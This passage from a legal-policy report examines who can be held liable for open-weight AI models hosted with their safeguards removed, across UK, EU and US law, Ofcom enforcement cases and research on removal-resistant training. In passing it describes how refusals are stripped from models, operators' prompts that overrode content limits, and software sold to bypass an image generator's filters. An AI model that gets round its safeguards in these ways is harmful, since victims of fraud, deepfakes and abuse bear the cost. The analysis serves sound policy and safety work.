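The retired teacher would again have a weak negligence claim, because courts in England rarely compensate purely financial loss. But a teacher in the UK probably wouldn't need to sue the host. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most people whom fraudsters trick into transferring money within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim. This spreads the loss across the payment industry without anyone having to identify the model that wrote the script.

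Hosts also face less risk from strict product liability than they do in the EU. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers "goods", and it is doubtful whether that includes software used over the internet. It also excuses people who supply a product outside the course of a business and not for profit. The new EU Directive doesn't apply in Great Britain, so the translator who took a dangerous dose on a chatbot's advice would have a much harder case if she lived in Manchester instead of Cologne. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, began reviewing the 1987 Act in 2025.

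A person shown in a fake sexual image has a better claim. UK data protection law allows compensation for distress, and a host whose model generates a recognisable picture of someone is probably processing that person's data. The exemption for personal and household use doesn't normally cover a public site.

A claimant could also argue that the host helped a user to commit a civil wrong. In *CBS Songs v Amstrad* (1988), record companies sued Amstrad for making a twin-deck cassette recorder and advertising it as a way to copy tapes. The House of Lords ruled for Amstrad, partly because Amstrad had no control over the machines after selling them. The uploader is in much the same position, but the host keeps control of the model and could refuse further requests.

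The UK also kept a general hosting defence from EU law, in the Electronic Commerce Regulations 2002. It protects commercial services from damages and criminal penalties for storing information that their users provide. Its conditions are much the same as those in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, and it has the same weakness for AI hosts. The defence could still protect a business that runs a gallery of images made elsewhere, though a court could order the business to take an image down.

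## Can regulators and courts reach a host who is small, anonymous or abroad?

Regulators in the UK and the EU can claim authority over hosts almost anywhere, but they have trouble collecting fines from hosts with no property in their territory. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, reports that by October 2026 Ofcom had issued 31 fines to 11 providers, totalling over £7 million. Two of the providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2 per cent of the total. Authorities in the host's own country can do much more if they can identify the host.

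### How far the laws extend

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who puts a system on the EU market, wherever they live. It also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU. Read literally, this covers a foreign host as soon as one visitor in Lyon uses one picture the system generated. But a recital describes this output as "intended to be used in the Union", so a host who never intended its output to be used there could argue that the rule doesn't apply.

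The Digital Services Act applies only to services with a substantial connection to the EU. A service has one if it is established there, has a significant number of users relative to a member state's population, or targets people there. A site doesn't qualify just because people in France can open it, but prices in euros or advertising aimed at French users would suggest that it targets France.

A service can come under the UK's Online Safety Act with very few British users. Slaughter and May's *How does Ofcom set penalties under the OSA* reports that Ofcom fined the file-sharing site Im.ge £20,000, although it estimated that the site had only 855 UK users a month. Child protection groups had found sexual abuse material on the site, and Ofcom relied on the risk of significant harm to apply the Act. An image generator with equally few British visitors and no shared gallery might fall outside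 the Act, because the age-check rules for such a site don't cover services based on their risk of harm.

An American state's courts can hear almost any claim against someone who lives there. Another state's courts can hear a claim only if the defendant directed some activity at that state and the claim relates to that activity. Running a website that people there can open is usually not enough, but an operator who knows where its users are may be at greater risk of being sued in their states. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the Ninth Circuit let a Californian sue the payment company Shopify in California because it had allegedly put tracking software on a phone it knew was there, even though Shopify did the same to shoppers everywhere.

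### A host in Ohio with users in Leeds and Lyon

Suppose the free public site has a gallery, its owner lives in Ohio, and some of its users are in Leeds and Lyon.

| Who acts | Basis for claiming authority | Could they collect money in Ohio? |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio court or US prosecutor | The owner lives there | Yes |
| Court in another US state | The owner directed activity at that state | Yes, if the judgment awards compensation |
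| Ofcom | Many UK users, a UK target market or a material risk of significant harm there | Probably not |
| French regulator under the Digital Services Act | Many French users or activity aimed at France | Probably not |
| French regulator under the AI Act | Supply in the EU, or output used there | Probably not |
| Victim in Leeds or Lyon with a judgment from a local court | An injury suffered at home | Possibly |

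American courts traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' fines, and Ohio's statute on foreign money judgments excludes them. But an Ohio court could enforce a French judgment ordering the owner to compensate a woman in Lyon for a fake sexual image. It would first have to be satisfied that the French court had jurisdiction, that the owner had proper notice and that the result didn't offend Ohio's public policy. She could instead sue in Ohio from the start, but the owner could then raise Section 230 as a defense.

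False accusations are harder to pursue from abroad. Under the SPEECH Act of 2010, an American court can't enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as much as American law does, or the defendant would have lost under American law. If the defendant is an online service, the judgment must also be consistent with Section 230.

The owner is easier to reach if they keep assets in Europe, such as a bank account. Griffiths explains that Ofcom can get a court judgment for the debt and send bailiffs to seize a company's UK assets. Katten's *A Byrne Storm is Brewing* adds that some breaches of the Online Safety Act are crimes, so an operator who travels to the UK may be arrested. Extradition from Ohio for ignoring Ofcom's letters is unlikely, because it normally requires conduct that is a crime in both countries.

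### What happened to the AI and adult sites Ofcom investigated

The closest case to a small image host concerned Undress.cc, a site that makes fake nude images from photographs. Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025) records that the regulator began investigating the site's operator in May 2025 over missing age checks. The company ignored a demand for information in June but answered it after Ofcom issued a provisional decision in September. In November Ofcom fined it £50,000 for the missing age checks and £5,000 for the late answer. Ofcom said the larger fine took account of the company's decision to block UK users soon after the investigation began. The company paid, and Ofcom closed the case in January 2026.

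Ofcom fined the site over children's access to pornography, not over the creation of sexual images of people without their consent. It could have done so even if everyone in the photographs had consented.

Ofcom can close a case without a fine if a site blocks UK users. Its *Investigation into Duplanto Ltd’s compliance with the duty* (2025) concerned pornhaven.ai, another site suspected of lacking age checks. The site's operator blocked UK users shortly after the age-check duty took effect, and Ofcom closed the case in March 2026 without deciding whether the company had broken the law.

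Of Ofcom's targets, Novi, which runs the companion chatbot site Joi.com, is the closest to a text host. Ofcom opened its *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance with the duty* (2026) in January 2026, over age checks and a missing assessment of whether children use the site. The case page lists the investigation as open and records no fine. Novi is not a small host. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026) puts the site's audience at nearly 6.5 million people a month, including 100,000 to 300,000 in the UK. The case can't rest on the chatbot's written replies alone, because text-only pornography is exempt from age checks.

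The two providers that paid were probably Itai Tech and First Time Videos, because their fines add up to exactly £135,000. First Time Videos is a pornography company that Ofcom fined £80,000, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom fines adult site over age check failures*. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told Parliament that four of the other fined sites had blocked the UK and three were still running with nothing changed.

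### The dispute with 4chan

4chan, an American discussion site where people post anonymously, has fought Ofcom's enforcement. Katten's *Lessons Learnt from Ofcom's First Enforcement of the Online Safety Act* reports that Ofcom contacted the company twice in spring 2025 before opening its investigation. In October, Ofcom fined it £20,000 for ignoring two demands for information. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) lists three more fines from March 2026: £450,000 for having no effective age checks, £50,000 for not assessing the risk of illegal content and £20,000 for inadequate terms of service. Daily penalties could bring the total to about £594,000. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels* reports that 4chan's lawyer sent Ofcom an AI-generated picture of a hamster in reply to its renewed demand for the £520,000 imposed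 in March.

4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington, D.C., in August 2025. Taylor Wessing's *4chan and Kiwifarms plead the First, the Fourth and the Fifth Amendments* (2025) describes their claims that Ofcom had violated their right to free speech and their protections against unreasonable searches and self-incrimination. They also argued that Ofcom should have delivered some documents through a treaty between the US and the UK. In September 2026 the court dismissed the case, as reported in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026).

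The dismissal didn't help Ofcom collect its fines. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes the judge as saying that 4chan has no operations abroad, so Ofcom would probably have to enforce any judgment in the United States. The judge also noted that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and don't necessarily have to enforce foreign penalties at all. Byrne, who represents 4chan, treats these remarks as close to final. They don't bind other courts because they weren't needed to decide the case, but they agree with the older American rule on foreign fines. Dawes has accepted that if foreign courts obstruct collection, Ofcom will at some point be unable to recover the money.

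Two bills pending in Congress as of October 2026 would go further. According to Tsai, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act would remove foreign regulators' immunity and let Americans sue them over their orders. Under either bill, the Ohio host could sue a foreign regulator that fined them.

The low collection rate understates Ofcom's influence. By Byrne's count, Ofcom had sent orders to about 200 American platforms, and only four, all Byrne's clients, had refused. A site may comply because it has British advertisers or customers, or because a dispute would cost more than blocking British users.

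The EU has had similar difficulty with Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition database from online photographs. Data protection authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands fined it about €90 million in total between 2022 and 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU, and by late 2025 it was not known to have paid any of the fines.

### Lawsuits and prosecutions

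In August 2024 San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification sites under California's unfair competition law, relying on state and federal laws against sexual deepfakes, revenge pornography and child sexual abuse material. The defendants were in several countries and included Itai Tech, which Ofcom began investigating nine months later. By June 2025 ten of the sites were offline or no longer available in California, and one American company, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business. Like Ofcom's cases in the UK, the suit did more to make sites unavailable locally than to collect money.

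Private companies can also pursue operators. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to sell access to its image generator, and software to bypass its filters. A Virginia court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft later named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft held the logs because the misuse ran through its own systems, an advantage that few victims of a small host would have.

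Criminal cases have mainly concerned people who made illegal images themselves. In October 2024 a court in Bolton sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison for offences that included selling computer-generated sexual images of children, some made to order from customers' photographs. The following month Danish police arrested a man accused of running a site that sold access to AI-made abuse images. Neither case tested whether someone commits a crime by running a general-purpose image model that other people use to make such images.

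None of these cases concerned an open-weight text model with its refusals removed. The closest known prosecution over text took place in Shanghai, where a court convicted two developers of the companion app Alien Chat in September 2025 of producing obscene material for profit. They had connected the app to an existing language model and written standing instructions that overrode its limits on sexual content. The court sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months, and both appealed. The case shows that a state can treat a chatbot's operators as the producers of what it writes. But it depended on a Chinese obscenity law that covers private text conversations between adults, and the developers ran a business within reach of the police.

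There could be other cases that attracted no attention. Ofcom announces its investigations, but police forces often don't, and a host who receives a lawyer's letter may switch the model off.

### Finding out who runs a model

An investigator usually starts with the server's network address. Public registries show which company holds that address. A cloud company will have the customer's account details and probably a record of payment. A household internet provider has to work out which subscriber had the address at a particular time, because home network addresses often change. American police can demand the subscriber's name with a subpoena. A private claimant normally has to sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court for permission to demand the name. English courts can make similar orders.

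Tracing a server on a home connection to its owner by IP address can fail if the internet provider has already deleted its records. Some providers also give many customers the same address, but strangers generally can't start a connection to a machine behind a shared address, so an open home server that they can reach probably has its own. An owner who routes traffic through a relay service hides the home address, so the investigator has to question the relay company first.

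The subscriber also may not be the person responsible. In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), the Ninth Circuit rejected a copyright claim against a man after someone used his internet connection to share a film. He ran an adult care home, and residents and visitors could have used the connection. The court held that being the subscriber was not enough to support the claim. Police with a warrant could settle who was responsible by finding the server in a subscriber's house, but a private claimant can't search the house.

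A public website leaves more traces. Its domain registrar has contact details and a payment record for the customer. However, the customer can give a false name, and registrars have hidden most personal details from the public since 2018. EU law now requires registrars to verify some of this information and to answer justified requests for it within 72 hours. Card payments to the site are better evidence of who runs it, because processors have to check who their merchants are. The free public site has no merchant account, but its owner probably pays someone for a domain name or a server.

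Companies that want to hide can be harder to find than amateurs. Griffiths says some operators deliberately incorporate in places where company registers reveal little. Ofcom fined AVS Group, which runs pornography sites, £1 million. According to Mondaq's *Ofcom fines adult website provider £1 million*, the BBC traced the platform behind the sites to an address in Belize shared by many companies, and asked whether AVS knew about the fine. In 2025, a New Jersey teenager sued the nudification service ClothOff. The company was registered in the British Virgin Islands, and her lawyers believed its operators were in Belarus.

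A regulator can act against a website's provider without knowing who the provider is. Ofcom's *Investigation into the provider of Fapello.com's compliance with the duty* produced a formal decision against "the provider of Fapello". Such a decision could support an application to block the site, but nobody can collect a fine or other debt from an unidentified person.

### Blocking a site or cutting off its money

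Ofcom can ask a court to order payment and advertising companies to stop dealing with a service, and internet providers to block access to it from the UK. The site remains online elsewhere, and Ofcom says neither it nor the UK courts can close a website down.

Griffiths asked Parliament to consider strengthening these powers. Ofcom can't get an order solely because a fine is unpaid, and it can't start court proceedings once a site has blocked UK users, even if the site could easily return. An urgent interim order needs almost as much evidence as a full one. Griffiths also wants clarification that an order can extend to new copies of a site without another court hearing. This would matter for a host who can move the same model to a new domain within hours.

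A determined user can get around both voluntary and court-ordered blocks with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes the user appear to be in another country. In July 2026 Ofcom said it could take no further legal action against a pro-suicide forum that had blocked most UK users, although people could still reach it through a VPN (Bennett, 2026, *Ofcom says no further legal action after forum geoblock*).

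Cutting off payments would hurt the paid service most. It could switch to cryptocurrency but would probably lose many ordinary customers. The free public site has no income to lose. Blocking the open home server is difficult because it may have no domain name and its network address can change. SentinelLABS saw more than a third of the open servers in its scan only once, so an address could be out of date by the time a court ordered it blocked.

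### Unpaid operators and text models

Nearly all the operators in this record were businesses. Ofcom says it chose its November 2025 targets by risk of harm, with particular attention to user numbers, and San Francisco targeted heavily visited sites. Neither approach would usually select a hobbyist with a few hundred visitors. Im.ge was the one small target, but Ofcom had reports of child sexual abuse material there.

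Unpaid operators may give in more easily than businesses because they have less to gain from staying open. Some British volunteers closed their forums, or planned to, before Ofcom had fined anyone. One forum, for hamster owners, shut in March 2025. The owner of the free public site could likewise block the UK at no cost. But the forum volunteers were identifiable and wanted to obey the law, so they are a poor guide to how an anonymous host who resents censorship would behave.

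The image cases are also an uncertain guide to cases about text. An investigator can visit a nudification site, see that it has no age check and record a breach the same day. A fake sexual image often identifies its victim, who can complain, but a fraud victim has probably never heard of the site that produced the scammer's script.

American free-speech law is another difficulty. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), relatives of three murder victims sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which the murderer had followed. A federal appeals court let the case proceed, but the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book. A host who offers a general text model to everyone would not concede that intent.

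## How much responsibility can fall on others in the chain?

When a host is anonymous or has no money, an injured person has reason to look for another defendant. The original developer is usually the richest candidate. The others are the user, who is usually the most to blame, the people who altered and copied the weights, the site that stored them, and the companies that supplied computing and processed payments. Most of these face little liability until they learn of specific illegal content or activity. The main exception is the developer of a very capable model, who has duties under EU law before anything goes wrong.

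### Licence terms and who can enforce them

After release, a developer's only formal control over a model is its licence, and some licences impose almost no conditions. Lawfare reports that Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell it. Other developers list forbidden uses. Meta's policy for recent Llama models prohibits any removal of safety measures, but this has had little visible effect. 10a Labs traced about half of the uncensored models with an identifiable Western base to Llama, though some of these may be based on versions released under older terms.

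Normally only the developer can enforce the terms of a model's licence. Someone injured with the help of an altered Llama model never agreed to the licence, so they can't sue for breach of it. Meta could sue the modifier for breach of contract, or for copyright infringement if the licence makes permission to use the model conditional on following its terms. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court accepted the copyright route for open-source software. But courts have not settled whether copyright covers weights, which are produced by training rather than written by an author. A developer also has little to gain from suing a hobbyist, since a judgment would not bring back copies that have already spread.

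Tse and colleagues add that use restrictions often disappear when people upload altered versions, so a host with a third-hand copy may never see them. If an uploader did see the restrictions, a court deciding whether that person acted carelessly could count it against them that they ignored an express ban.

Under most open licences, the developer also supplies the model "as is" and accepts no liability. This disclaimer may defeat a host's claim against the developer, but it doesn't bind someone who was hurt and never accepted the licence.

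### Is the developer responsible for what others remove?

Developers can't plausibly claim that they didn't foresee the removal of safeguards. According to the law firm Akerman, Google called the removal of refusals "a known technical challenge facing all open models", and one modifier said he altered Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that American courts have long admitted companies' safety reports and risk analyses as evidence of what those companies knew or should have foreseen. Z.AI would find it especially hard to deny foresight, because the framework it wrote with Concordia AI recommends unrestricted release only if the risk is acceptable for uncensored versions too.

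A developer can reply that somebody else deliberately changed the product. American courts have heard this argument many times about machinery. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker's hand was crushed. New York's highest court ruled for the manufacturer, despite evidence that the company knew how the factory used the machine. The court reasoned that a manufacturer doesn't have to design safety features that nobody can defeat. In 1998 the same court qualified this in *Liriano v. Hobart*, where a shop had removed the guard from a meat grinder. It held that the manufacturer could still be liable for failing to warn about the danger of using the grinder without the guard. Some other states let a jury hold manufacturers liable for alterations they should have foreseen.

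A warning would accomplish little here, since modifiers remove refusals on purpose. If a user of the paid service poisons someone, the developer can also point out that the service chose to remove the refusals and sell the result, and that the user chose to commit the crime.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) would limit this defence. It discusses users who trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, and argues that a developer with weak safeguards should not escape liability by blaming those users, and that only a sophisticated attack should break the causal link. Applied to open-weight models, this rule would remove the defence almost entirely, because removing the safeguards takes minutes and needs no expertise. The developer would then be responsible for publishing the weights at all. A court might well hesitate to go that far, because many people use open-weight models lawfully and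 one developer's refusals are about as easy to remove as another's.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives developers a similar defence if the defect probably did not exist when they released the product. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) places product liability on those who deploy modified models. That is right for the paid service but not for unpaid operators, whom the Directive mostly excludes. A claimant could try to hold the developer liable by arguing that the model was defective from the start because its safeguards were too easy to remove. The success of that argument depends on whether anyone knows how to build safeguards that are harder to remove.

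### Could removal-resistant safeguards become a standard of care?

Training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge intact, so anyone who undoes the training can use that knowledge. Researchers have therefore tried to keep models from learning dangerous material. In the most thorough public test, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had filtered text related to biological threats. They used a keyword search to flag suspect documents, and in one version they then used a small AI classifier to select which to discard. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

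The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. When the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training, the models resisted for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier methods, which add protection after the main training, had failed within a few hundred steps.

This is an advance, but a narrow one. The models were small and not competitive with commercial ones, and the tests used multiple-choice questions about harmless stand-ins for dangerous facts. A filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone gave it in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps is not much computing. They think the real obstacle for an attacker would be finding good training material. The dataset they used for their own attacks, together with its test questions, cost its creators more than $200,000.

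Filtering also appears to limit a model's knowledge without making it less willing to help with misuse. A model doesn't need rare facts to write a phishing email or a bank-fraud script, so filtering would not have prevented the retired teacher's loss. In earlier studies, filtering out toxic text did not produce models that reliably resisted misuse. Casper and colleagues report mixed results even for scientific knowledge, since one implementation of filtering seems to have been ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss models. They consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

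The lack of a settled industry practice doesn't establish that a developer acted reasonably in not filtering its training data. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that some leading developers had mentioned filtering their data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they judged the result. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that the crews would have known about if they had received a radio forecast. Few tugs carried reliable radios, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution.

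Filtering for biological and chemical weapons looks like that kind of precaution, because it costs little compared with training and the possible loss is enormous. If the results hold for larger models, a developer who publishes a very capable model without trying it will struggle to defend that choice as reasonable. No comparable safeguard exists for fraud, harassment and most malware, so a court could not fault a developer for omitting one. Image models differ because a developer can keep abuse images and pornography out of the training data. This matters because, according to Casper and colleagues, altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

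US federal law requires none of this. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), no federal policy makes developers build in particular safeguards, and the voluntary safety checks the Trump administration introduced in August 2026 don't cover open models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes both banning open models and exempting them from the checks, arguing that even their ordinary use carries foreseeable risks that developers should have to reduce.

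### What the EU demands of the most capable models

EU law is stricter with developers whose models pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that publishing such a model under an open-source licence doesn't exempt its developer from notifying the Commission and taking steps to make the model safe.

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but a developer who doesn't follow it must show compliance by other means. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as further training meant to defeat them. The developer must take its release plans into account, so refusals that would be adequate for a model behind a company's own website may be inadequate for one that anybody can download. The Code suggests filtering training data and holding back the weights at first.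 If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must take measures such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, but after an open release a recall affects only people who choose to cooperate.

These duties in the Code come closer than anything in American law to making developers responsible for the removal of safeguards, but they cover few developers. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have them. A victim also can't use the Code to claim compensation, except perhaps as evidence of what a careful developer would have done.

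Holding back the weights has limits too. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 before widening access and then publishing the weights. The weights were published in August 2026, and Abliteration began selling a version without refusals on August 31. A staged release gives defenders time to prepare, but it doesn't make the safeguards harder to remove once the weights are public.

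### The uploader and the people who copy the files

The uploader doesn't run a service or produce any output, so many of the rules that apply to hosts don't cover the uploader, including the UK's age checks and the EU's duty to mark AI-generated content. The most serious exception is the UK offence of supplying an image generator for fake intimate images.

An uploader sued for negligence over a text model would have weaker versions of the developer's defences. The uploader could argue that others ran the model and committed the crime, but not that someone else removed the safeguards. The claimant would still need to show that this particular upload made a difference when thousands of similar ones were available. That will usually be impossible unless the host or user kept the file and its origin is clear.

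The uploader also has a free-speech argument in the United States. An appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The comparison with weights is loose because nobody reads them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme for them. An uploader's description of the model is certainly speech, but it can be evidence of intent, and strong evidence if it recommends the model for breaking into strangers' accounts.

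Redistributors have a stronger defence than the people who removed the safeguards, because they haven't changed how the model behaves. How much they know varies a lot. The largest one in 10a Labs' survey describes itself as a team and takes public requests, with about 3,000 discussions on its request page. Since 80 per cent of what it publishes is uncensored, it can't credibly claim not to know what it is converting. But under American law, liability for helping with a wrong generally requires knowing about the wrong itself, such as a customer's planned fraud, and not just that the model lacks refusals.

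10a Labs calls redistribution the narrowest point in the supply because a few accounts make most of the copies, while 61 per cent of modifiers have published only one model. Pressure on a handful of redistributors would therefore affect more downloads than pressure on hundreds of modifiers. This is a practical reason to regulate redistributors, but it does not show that they are more at fault.

### When does a repository know that a model is illegal?

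The protections for hosting fit a repository much better than someone who runs a model, since the weights are information that a user stored. In the United States, Section 230 probably protects a repository from most claims over uploaded models, even after a complaint. The repository would be at greater risk if it recruited or helped modifiers, as the government alleged in the EZ Lynk case. In the EU and the UK, a repository has to remove illegal material once it knows about it. EU law forbids governments to impose a general duty to search for such material, so the argument will be about what the site learns from a complaint.

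A repository learns little from a complaint that a text model "answers anything". None of the three jurisdictions bans a text model just because it doesn't refuse requests, and most uncensored models are probably lawful to publish. The repository would learn more from a page that advertises an image model as a way to undress a named woman and includes samples. If there is evidence that the modifier trained a model on images of child abuse, the repository should remove the model immediately, whatever the jurisdiction. Many complaints will fall between these cases, and a repository can't resolve them by reading the model's description. Running every suspect model to see what it produces would be expensive, and for abuse images the test itself could be a crime.

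Repositories' own rules are stricter than the law in places, but enforcement is patchy. Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Most of them don't obviously break the company's ban on models designed for attacks, which is one reason taking down a single model in October changed so little. The position on sexual images is harder to defend. *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reports that researchers found a majority of the site's models would generate non-consensual deepfakes. The finding must refer to some group of image models, since most models on the site don't make pictures, but it suggests the problem goes well beyond a few uploads.

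GitHub openly allows software for removing refusals. Akerman quotes its reasoning that code that can be misused has educational value and provides "a net benefit to the security community".

A site usually isn't liable to a victim for breaking its own published rules, but it can be liable for breaking a personal promise. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend posted fake profiles with nude pictures of her, and a Yahoo executive told her the company would take them down, but it didn't. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar a claim based on that promise.

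The models a repository features may matter more than the number of files it stores. 10a Labs found that 43 per cent of the applications it studied mentioned Ollama in their instructions, while 14 per cent mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. A single family of models powered 30 per cent of the applications, mainly because Ollama's library offered it by default. Dropping a default listing would not remove existing copies, but it could reduce casual use more than deleting hundreds of obscure pages.

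### Companies that supply computing and payments

A cloud company's contract usually forbids illegal use and lets the company suspend a customer who breaks the rules. Victims can't enforce that contract, and the company often can't tell that anyone has broken it. The company can see the account, the payment method and how heavily the graphics card is used, but the requests and answers are normally encrypted in transit. Reading them on the machine the customer rents would alarm other customers with confidential data.

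These companies are well protected for that reason. EU law treats a firm that rents out servers as a hosting service, which has to act only when it knows of illegal content or activity. A firm that only carries traffic keeps its protection even when it knows, although a court can order it to act. A cloud company that receives a convincing complaint about the free public site can't remove one bad answer from a customer's machine, so it can only pass the complaint on or switch the machine off.

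Payment companies have more influence than legal responsibility. In *Perfect 10 v. Visa* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that card companies were not liable for copyright infringement by websites whose payments they processed. But in 2022, a California trial judge allowed a claim against Visa to proceed at an early stage of a suit by a woman whose childhood sexual abuse had appeared on Pornhub. She claimed that Visa had knowingly helped the site's owner profit from such videos. Cases like this give payment companies a reason to drop a risky customer before anyone proves a crime, as happened to Civitai. The customer has little chance to object, and the paid service could lose its card payments over lawful erotica as easily as over fraud.

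### Which points of control still work after release?

Much the same problem has come up in the American debate about export controls. In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, but left out open-weight models. Just Security argues that controls on open models would be porous, and a rule about exports would do little about misuse at home anyway. Events in June 2026 supported the argument that controls would be porous. The department told Anthropic to block foreigners' access to its two most capable models. The company couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The next day Z.AI released GLM-5.2 and promoted it as a model without borders.

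Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) concludes that controls can still work after the developer has lost control, but only at the right chokepoints. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* looks for these chokepoints where people use AI, in cloud services, identity checks and monitoring. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) likewise argues that the firms providing access to models are often best placed to act, though the Center publishes Truth on the Market, so the two sources are not independent. *Responsibility follows control*, from dri.es, adds separate support by proposing that each rule target whoever controls the decision in question.

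The case for holding hardware suppliers responsible is persuasive for models too large to run at home, because anyone serving them has to rent a lot of hardware, and the supplier can find out who that is. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies report foreign customers who train very powerful models, but the rule never took effect, and it covered training, not running a finished model. A model that fits on a laptop can be served from home with only electricity and an internet connection, so there is no hardware supplier to ask who is hosting it.

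### The user

Criminal law puts the main responsibility on the user because the user decides to commit the crime and usually carries it out, while the others may not know that it is happening. The developer of one program for removing refusals made a version of this argument to NPR, comparing AI models to search engines and calling criminal use a consequence of their being tools. The argument is hard to fault as an account of who deserves the most blame, but it doesn't show that everyone else is blameless, because the law has never required a victim to choose one wrongdoer.

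But victims often can't collect compensation from users. A fraudster may be abroad or unidentified, and liability insurance generally excludes deliberate harm. A criminal conviction doesn't solve this. US federal courts must order many offenders to compensate their victims, but the Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that $110 billion of this compensation was unpaid and that prosecutors considered $100 billion of it uncollectible. The retired teacher could have a court order for the thief to repay the full $20,000 and never receive any of it.

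Sometimes the user is also the victim. The translator in Cologne who followed dangerous medical advice committed no crime, and her own carelessness would only reduce her claim against the paid service.

### Dividing the damages

If a court finds several defendants liable for one injury, it has to decide how much each must pay, and the rules for this vary among American states. Suppose a user of the paid service poisons someone with its help. The victim has $200,000 in medical bills and lost earnings, and the jury adds $100,000 for pain and suffering. It assigns 70 per cent of the fault to the user, 20 per cent to the paid service, which is the only one of the three with any money, and 10 per cent to the person who published a component the service relied on.

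| Rule | What the paid service owes | What the victim goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Each defendant pays only its own share | $60,000 | $240,000 |
| California: full economic loss, but only its own share of pain and suffering | $220,000 | $80,000 |
| Each defendant owes the whole amount | $300,000 | Nothing |

Some states that normally limit defendants to their own share of the damages make an exception when a defendant carelessly failed to guard against the very crime that occurred. The defendant then has to cover the criminal's share too. A host without filters is an obvious candidate for that exception, if the court accepts that the host had a duty to guard against the crime.

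In England, and where several businesses are liable under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a victim can generally recover full compensation from any one of those responsible. Whoever pays can then claim contributions from the others, but this is worth little if one is in prison and the other is anonymous. Under such a rule, a large developer found even 5 per cent at fault could have to pay for the whole injury. Developers therefore have much more at stake in the argument over whether the causal link is broken than their likely share of the blame suggests.

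## Which duties on small hosts could be enforced?

Three duties could be enforced against small hosts: putting a login on private servers, acting on complaints, and blocking sexual images of children and of real people who haven't consented. Age and identity checks suit paid services but are too expensive for unpaid hosts. A general duty to keep logs, a licensing scheme or compulsory insurance would mostly bind people who already obey the law.

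These judgments rest on five tests. A workable duty:

- binds someone the authorities can identify
- has breaches that an outsider can detect without seizing a computer
- costs little enough for an unpaid operator to comply
- reduces harm and doesn't just move users to private machines, where nobody can see or stop them
- survives legal challenges based on free speech and privacy

No duty can be enforced against a host who hides successfully, so the comparison of duties concerns other hosts, including careless hobbyists, small businesses and people who would comply if someone told them how.

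### Are weights and outputs speech?

Free speech objections matter most in the United States, where courts can strike down a statute that violates the First Amendment. If a law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually apply *strict scrutiny*. The government must show that it has a compelling reason and no less restrictive way to achieve its aim, and it usually loses. If a law burdens speech while aiming at something else, courts apply *intermediate scrutiny*. The government must then show that it has an important reason and that the law does not burden speech substantially more than necessary.

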